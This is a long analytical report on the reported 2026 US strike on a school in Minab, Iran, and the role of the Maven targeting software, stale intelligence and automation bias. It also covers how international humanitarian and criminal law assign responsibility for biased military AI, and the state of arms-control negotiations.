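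A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. Three sources told Cohen that leaders had also failed to order the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official disputed the implication, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military.

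In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from a probe of a strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

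The next day the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own report, which concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It had examined satellite images, videos and munitions, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The second missile hit the upper floor after children had moved there, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

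The mission's finding about the point of impact rules out a stray missile. It is consistent with the reports of a wrong database entry, because an accurate missile would hit a building wrongly listed as a target. The finding does not show whether anyone involved knew that the building was a school. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it lacked the American records that could show this.

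On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon to set a publication date. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The system can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating old targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) takes these details from Bloomberg and adds that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself.

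Flagging could help scarce analysts use their time better. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags 16 of them along with 10 per cent of the other 980. Analysts would have 114 sites to recheck, which would take 38 hours at 20 minutes each. Rechecking the whole list would take 333 hours.

The four civilian buildings that the software missed would remain. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff trusted Maven to catch old intelligence even before it could, and they may now trust it more. Central Command could guard against this by rechecking a random sample of unflagged sites. Unless someone also corrects the databases, a building that Maven flags today could reappear as a valid target in another system.

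### Bias, old data, over-trust or haste

The reports support four explanations of the strike to very different degrees:

| Explanation | Reported evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The database entry was years out of date, and the 2019 note never reached it | The entry's full editing history |
| Organisational choice of speed | Commanders bypassed warnings, and staff cuts left few people to check for civilian harm | Orders, staffing records and the time spent on each approval |
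| Automation bias | Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Trials in which staff judge the same files with and without a recommendation |
| Algorithmic bias | No published error rates | Maven's error rates by region and type of site |

Stale data is the best-supported explanation. The preliminary inquiry and sources for CNN and Bloomberg all describe it, and anyone can see from satellite images that the site had changed. But stale data explains only why the error existed, not why the military failed to find it for years.

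If warnings were bypassed, as reported, haste is the most convincing reason that nobody found the error in time. More time alone might not have helped, since earlier reviewers had looked at the building without correcting its entry. But heeding the warnings would have meant getting new information, and a current satellite image would have shown a school. If the reports are accurate, commanders knew that some of their intelligence was old and chose not to wait.

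Automation bias is harder to establish. Bloomberg's sources said that staff relied on Maven to notice old intelligence, while CNN's said that the military's systems had already warned about it. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared on a screen that Maven's users did not see, or if commanders dismissed them before other staff worked on the list. A commander who saw a warning and approved the strike anyway ignored one machine output while accepting another, and automation bias would not explain the decision to override the warning. Logs of what each person saw would help distinguish these cases, as the tapes did for the Vincennes.

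A trial could then measure the effect of Maven's recommendation. Central Command could give targeting officers old files, including some for buildings that have since become schools or clinics, and randomly mark half of them as recommended by Maven. If officers approved the outdated sites equally often with and without the mark, over-trust in Maven would be an unlikely cause.

One wrong target cannot show algorithmic bias, which requires a pattern of errors, but such a pattern could plausibly arise. The New York Times reports that the DIA had long focused less on Iran's navy than on its missiles. If entries for naval sites are older as a result, people who live, work or study near former naval buildings face a greater risk of a mistaken strike. The military could test this by comparing the age and accuracy of entries for naval and missile sites.

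The remedy depends on what went wrong. New training data for Maven would not have changed the school's entry in the database, and a course on automation bias would not stop a commander who knowingly skips a check. A rule that blocks any target whose intelligence is older than a set limit would address both problems, but it would also slow the start of a war.

### What leaks and journalism cannot show

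None of this reporting shows how often Maven is right. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 13 mistaken strikes, and one in 100 would mean about 130. The attack on Minab is consistent with either error rate. Journalists are most likely to discover a mistaken strike when it kills many people in a recognisable place, so they will miss many others, such as a strike on an empty warehouse.

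Maven's published accuracy figures measure only how well it recognises objects in images. Software could identify every building correctly and still pass on false information about what happens inside. The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender is closer to what outsiders need, but it comes from anonymous descriptions of one internal check.

Leaks also rarely reveal what would have happened without the software. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case from the 2019 American raid in Barisha, Syria, on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat who said they were driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed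 by mistake.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but without that detection the commander might never have had to judge whether the people in it were a threat.

For comparison, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This undermines the claim that AI had already made strikes safer, but it does not prove that AI made them more dangerous, because commanders may have changed the number of strikes or the rules for approving them at the same time.

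The Pentagon could produce a useful estimate of its error rate without revealing its methods. Independent investigators with security clearance could draw 500 targets at random from the list for the first day in Iran and establish what each site was. If 2 per cent were civilian, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. To find out whether Maven made targeting more or less accurate, the investigators would also need to check, in the same way, a sample of sites that people had nominated without it.

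## Legal and policy analysis of accountability

A biased system can lead an army to break the law, and leave its government owing compensation, without anyone committing a crime. International criminal law mostly punishes people who acted with intent and knowledge, and operators of targeting software often know little about its errors. The Minab strike raises this problem, because everyone who approved it may have believed the school was a military building.

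### Which errors break which rule

International humanitarian law has no rule about bias as such, so lawyers look at what a biased output led an army to do. SIPRI connects the possible errors to the rules roughly as follows:

| Error | Example | Rule at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks a civilian or civilian building as a target | A religious gathering makes a hall look like a command post | Distinction, and the duty to verify targets |
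| Software fails to recognise a surrender | A fighter surrenders without raising both arms | Distinction, which also protects fighters who surrender |
| Software fails to detect civilians near a target | An estimate based on phone activity leaves out people without phones | Proportionality, and the duty to minimise civilian harm |
| Software misses a fighter | It learned only from images of men and overlooks a woman | None, though the army loses an opportunity |

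Wrongly flagging a person does not always breach the rule of distinction. Experts disagree about how specific a target profile has to be. Some think that broad profiles based on age, sex or patterns of behaviour cannot satisfy a rule that requires a judgement about each person. Others think the law gives armies wide discretion. SIPRI suggests limiting that discretion by ruling out criteria that are unreasonable and produce foreseeable, systematic errors. If an army learns that its software keeps flagging migrant workers because they use prepaid phones, but changes nothing, it is in a much weaker legal position than an army that makes the same mistake once.

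The principle of distinction also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one. The rule sets no maximum error rate, so no one can determine from a test result alone whether a weapon is too inaccurate to use.

The risk of bias also depends on the type of target. A weapons depot is a military objective by nature, but a house is one only while fighters use it. To classify the house, software has to interpret what people do there, which leaves more room for bias. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would therefore limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and keep them out of populated areas. They also broadly agreed that a weapon not designed to recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used against people.

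### Why precautions carry most of the weight

Whether a biased output leads to a breach of distinction or proportionality depends largely on what the attackers could reasonably have foreseen. The duty to take precautions is often easier to apply, because it concerns what they did to inform themselves. SIPRI concludes that users who act on a flawed recommendation, without considering possible bias or verifying the target, breach this duty rather than the rule of distinction. Establishing that breach does not require proof that they intended the harm, and negligence may be enough.

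SIPRI argues that the duty applies long before a strike, when the software is designed, so developers who collected all their data from Western media outlets might already have failed to meet it. For this reason, the SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo write that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

The duty to take precautions also removes an incentive to stay ignorant. If only actual knowledge mattered, an army could protect itself by never counting errors separately for each community. Under this duty, a lawyer can argue that counting them separately was feasible.

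The duty to verify targets requires more checking when more time and resources are available. A Patriot crew with a minute to act can check very little, while planners who spend weeks on a list of fixed sites can check a great deal. States have not said how certain an officer must be before acting on software's output, or whether verification must include a deliberate check for bias.

### What a commander needs to know

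SIPRI's experts wanted operators to know what the training data represented, how people labelled it, how developers trained the system and how the system performed in tests. Some government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to its training data. But companies often keep that data secret, and some technical experts doubt that anyone can adequately audit a machine-learning system.

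A commander can decide lawfully without most of this information, but not without relevant error rates. Suppose 20 adults and 20 children are near a target, and the software misses civilians at the average daytime rates that Li and colleagues measured for pedestrian detectors, about 19 per cent for adults and 41 per cent for children.

| | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
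| Detected by the software | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Estimate corrected with the overall miss rate | – | – | 35 |
| Estimate corrected with separate miss rates | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The overall miss rate in those tests was about 19 per cent because nearly all the pedestrians were adults. A commander who knows only that figure will still underestimate the number of people at risk by five, all of them children.

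Proportionality requires a reasonable assessment of foreseeable civilian harm, not certainty about it. A commander who knows the miss rate for children but still uses the raw count of 28 has ignored foreseeable harm. If the commander never received the miss rate, they may have acted reasonably, and the fault then lies with whoever failed to measure it or pass it on.

SIPRI leaves open whether it is too much to expect operators to spot bias during fast operations. Armies could reduce the burden by having specialists build the corrections into the estimate. The commander would then see, for example, a corrected estimate of 40 people instead of a raw count of 28 and a table of miss rates.

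Commanders have to make these judgements before they activate an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the judgements can become obsolete if the weapon operates for a long time or its surroundings change. Commanders therefore also need to know how long the test results will remain a reasonable guide.

### Whether unequal error is itself unlawful

The closest thing to a rule against bias is the prohibition of adverse distinction, meaning unfavourable treatment because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics. The prohibition also covers indirect discrimination. SIPRI gives the example of a prison camp that serves everyone the same meal, regardless of religious dietary restrictions.

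The rule against discrimination in the law of war certainly protects people in an enemy's power, such as prisoners of war, but whether it also applies to targeting is unsettled. If it does, an army could breach it by using software that systematically overlooks a minority when counting civilians, even if each strike is proportionate.

SIPRI draws on human rights law to list four conditions for an unlawful distinction. The treatment must be unfavourable, the people affected must be in a similar situation to others who are treated better, the difference must be based on an identifiable characteristic, and it must lack an objective and reasonable justification. The last condition would make the dispute over fairness measures a legal one. An army whose software wrongly flags civilians in one community three times as often as those in another would have to justify the gap, and would need evidence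 for any claim about base rates.

States that reject this reading must still take constant care to spare all civilians, which, according to SIPRI, arguably includes preventing discriminatory effects. The two positions may therefore differ less in practice than in doctrine, but a clear rule would make it harder for an army to treat unequal error as a purely technical matter.

### What a weapons review can catch

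Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

Reviewers can compare the training data with the places where the army intends to use the weapon, and ask for error rates for different groups of people. They can then approve the weapon for some uses only, such as attacks on radars in areas without civilians. But if lawyers first see a system when it is finished, a defence ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of using an unlawful weapon.

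A single review cannot catch errors that appear later. A state could approve a system on the condition that it is reviewed again whenever it receives a major software update or is used in a new region.

Decision-support systems may escape legal review. Article 36 requires review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A government can argue that a program that ranks buildings is none of these, because it does not fire at anything. Others can reply that software is part of an army's method of warfare if it influences which buildings the army bombs.

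The second, broader reading makes more sense. Suppose engineers install a classifier that identifies buildings in an attack drone and also connect it to an officer's screen. On the narrow reading, only the drone needs a review, although the classifier makes the same mistakes in both uses. Blanchard and Bruun warn that time pressure and automation bias can effectively turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, because the person using it passively approves its recommendations. The case for exempting such software depends on human checks that the army may not carry out.

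### Operators and commanders in criminal law

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. An operator who believes a school is a barracks because the software misidentified it does not intend to attack a school. Automation bias therefore works almost like a defence, since the more operators trust the software, the harder it is to show that they knew the target was civilian.

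Good statistics complicate this. In the earlier example, 17 per cent of recommendations about community B were wrong. If a commander approved 20 of them without further checks, and the errors were independent, the probability of at least one wrong target would be:

1 − 0.83²⁰ ≈ 0.98

A commander who knows that one target in six is wrong would be almost certain that some strikes would hit the wrong people, without knowing which ones. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued that some mistakes in war can be criminally culpable, and a known pattern of errors is a strong candidate for that treatment. But a prosecutor would normally have to prove what the commander intended and knew about a particular attack. General awareness of the error rate probably does not amount to an intention to attack civilians.

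Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, would be a better fit. In the Galić case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person can wilfully attack civilians through recklessness, but not through negligence. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a reckless commander might be guilty under the tribunal's case law but not under the Statute.

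Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crimes, given the circumstances. However, the subordinates must have committed a crime. If the operators made an honest mistake, a commander who ignored warnings about faulty software would not be responsible under this rule.

After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It reasoned that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

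### Developers and their limits on use

Developers may understand a system's faults better than its users do, yet they are even harder to prosecute. They usually finish their work long before an attack and without knowing where it will happen. The Rome Statute punishes people who help with a crime if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and a careless choice of training data does not meet that test.

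Responsibility is also spread among many people. One company may train a general model, another may adapt it, contractors may label the images and an army may choose the threshold. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem". The problem becomes worse when nobody can explain an output, because investigators cannot tell whose decision caused an error.

Civil claims face other obstacles. Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in Koohi v. United States (1992), because American law bars claims that arise from combat in wartime. A company whose targeting software caused a similar disaster would probably rely on that decision.

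Suppliers can restrict what an army does with their products. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then barred the company and found other suppliers. A supplier's refusal can be useful evidence about reliability, since few buyers know a model as well as its maker. But restrictions in a contract protect civilians only while the buyer needs that supplier. A limit on fully autonomous weapons also would not have covered Maven's recommendations in Iran, because people approved the strikes.

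### The state's responsibility

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. This makes it the most promising party to hold responsible for errors that come from many small decisions. The state chose the system, decided how much to test it and trained its operators, so it has little excuse for not understanding what it fielded.

States have sometimes paid for mistakes without convicting anyone. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. After its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for damage to the building.

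Both payments followed pressure from another government. Civilians without a government to press their case may get nothing, and often no court has authority over the state that harmed them. Someone also has to prove that the state broke a rule. If the rule requires feasible precautions, the evidence is in test results, logs and orders that the state holds.

Legal judgements take a long time. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is not suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack that kills civilians. States have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and to do so they need systems that keep records good enough to reconstruct a decision.

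### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that we could not fairly hold anyone responsible for deaths caused by advanced autonomous weapons. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and they cannot control what the weapon learns after they release it. The commander ordered its use but did not determine which targets it would choose. The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish it because it cannot suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature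 to bear full responsibility themselves.

One reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for letting it loose in a playground. A commander who deploys a weapon without understanding when it will fail has made a similar choice. Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted it for weapons such as artillery, which sometimes miss, but thought it became unfair as machines made more of the decisions.

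Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility can be shared. Senior officers set the conditions in which a weapon operates, and developers determine what it can do, so each can answer for their own part. This matches how armies already make most targeting decisions.

These replies work well for current systems. People chose the thresholds for Lavender and Maven and removed the checks on their output, and each of them could have asked for better evidence about the software's errors. Sparrow's argument is stronger for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, provided that the people who launched it could not reasonably have known how it would change. Even then, they may be to blame for using something so unpredictable near civilians.

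Someone can be morally responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon without being criminally liable for it. The failures easiest to attribute to someone, such as inadequate testing or a skipped check, are mostly negligent, and international criminal law rarely punishes negligence. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing part of this legal gap with "war torts", under which states would have to compensate people harmed in war. Victims would benefit without anyone having to decide what an operator knew. War torts might do less to deter careless officers, however, because the state would pay the compensation.

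### Reliance on stale data at Minab

*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) applies the law to the reported facts of the Minab strike. Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, published it less than a month after the attack.

He argues that the strike breached the rule of distinction on its face because the building was a school. The United States reads the rule less strictly and accepts an attack if it was based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Under that reading, the dispute is about whether the belief was reasonable.

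The breach of the duty to take precautions is clearer. The target was a fixed building, its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images, and the entry was years out of date. Orenstein finds this hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. He treats it as a separate violation that would stand even if the officers honestly believed the entry.

The same failure affected the proportionality assessment. Officers who thought the building was an empty military facility would have expected few civilian deaths, so the strike could have looked proportionate. A military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same database entry would not have found the mistake either. These safeguards added little protection because none supplied new information about the building.

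Orenstein writes that software such as Maven may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may amplify existing failures. In either case, the officers remain responsible for verification.

### Whether anyone at Minab committed a crime

Orenstein thinks a prosecution for war crimes is unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. He adds that commanders would be liable only if they knew of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors and a less demanding one to military commanders. His conclusion probably still holds, since commanders cannot be responsible for a subordinate's crime if no subordinate committed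 one. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute in any case.

Orenstein wrote before CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated information. If that is true, the commanders knew they were taking a risk, but a general warning about old data does not show that they knew about this school. The sources' account therefore strengthens the case for a breach of precautions, and perhaps for recklessness, much more than the case for intent.

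The UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Even some lawyers critical of the United States were not persuaded. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although it says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Amnesty International (2026) had earlier described circumstances in which the attack would amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack". The outcome therefore depends on whether recklessness is enough for this crime and on American records that remain secret.

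Orenstein sees a more realistic route in American military law, which makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence, but not that they intended to hit a school.

This route is limited too, because it applies only to people in uniform and would not reach a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an employee of Palantir. The prosecutor would also have to connect the failure to a particular person, and several people reviewed the building over the years without correcting its entry. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings would be easier to identify.

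### What governments require on bias and training

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires personnel to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in the AI capabilities of weapons. It also requires training that helps operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These requirements come from the 2023 version, which predates the update ordered in June 2026. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it is less clear whether it covers separate software such as Maven. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which systems have to meet the requirements.

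The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which the United States launched and dozens of states endorsed, is not legally binding, but it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states say they should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, and should train people who use or approve military AI well enough to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

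Neither document sets a maximum error rate or requires separate rates for different groups of people. An army could formally comply by giving its officers a general lecture on bias, without telling them how often their own software is wrong.

In a 2024 working paper for the UN talks, Austria, Germany and seven other states warned that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". Ireland, one of the nine, has separately said a future framework should include positive obligations on bias. The UN expert group's rolling text calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control, but it is still a draft, and its definition of a weapon leaves out most decision-support systems. SIPRI found in 2025 that the documents states had agreed in these talks did not reflect the issue of bias.

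States' own submissions show how low a priority it is. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons. A coding of 45 submissions produced these results:

| Position | Share of submissions |
|---|---:|
| Stresses human control over the use of force | 89% |
| Refers to ethical concerns | 89% |
| Supports a new legally binding instrument | 67% |
| Mentions algorithmic, racial, gender or data bias | 33% |
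| Supports a comprehensive ban | 24% |

About 15 governments mentioned bias in their submissions, compared with 40 that stressed human control. The count does not show whether a submission proposed anything, and it covers only states that chose to reply, so the share among all UN members could differ. Still, governments that rely on human control have good reason to care about bias, because a person who does not know where a system tends to fail has limited control over it.

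### The outcome of the November 2026 conference

Halfway through the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that wants a treaty. But the conference works by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty even if the rest support it.

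*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

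The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any state that opposes a treaty can object again when the group makes that recommendation.

Even a successful treaty might not cover decision-support software such as Maven. Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add such software to the existing talks on weapons, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. Adding it to talks that have already lasted more than a decade could delay both subjects. A separate process would be more likely to produce detailed rules on verification and testing, if enough governments wanted one.

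### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that states do not need new rules. In its 2024 submission, Russia said it saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. Canada was more open to a treaty but said it was unclear what gaps one would fill.

Existing law already applies to biased military systems. The duty to take precautions covers careless testing and unverified targets, and Orenstein found a violation at Minab without needing new law. But the requirement to do "everything feasible" gives officers little guidance on how many cases to test, which groups to compare or when a warning about old data should stop a strike. Governments could answer these questions through national rules and public statements about how they interpret the law, without waiting for a treaty, but so far few have done so.

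Another objection is that strict rules would give an advantage to enemies who ignore them. The Pentagon is trying to move faster, and its new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Excessive caution can also do harm. In 2003, an Air Force rule about permission to fire effectively took the Patriot out of the war.

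This objection is strongest for air defence, where a delay of seconds can kill the people a weapon is supposed to protect, and much weaker for planned attacks on fixed buildings. Checking each site against a current satellite image would have taken American planners some time before the war with Iran, but a school could not move or attack anyone during the delay. Measuring error rates before deployment does not slow a strike, and an army that knows where its software fails will also waste fewer missiles on the wrong targets. The sensible approach is to set strict verification rules for planned strikes and rely more on prior testing and narrow operating limits when there is no time to verify a target.
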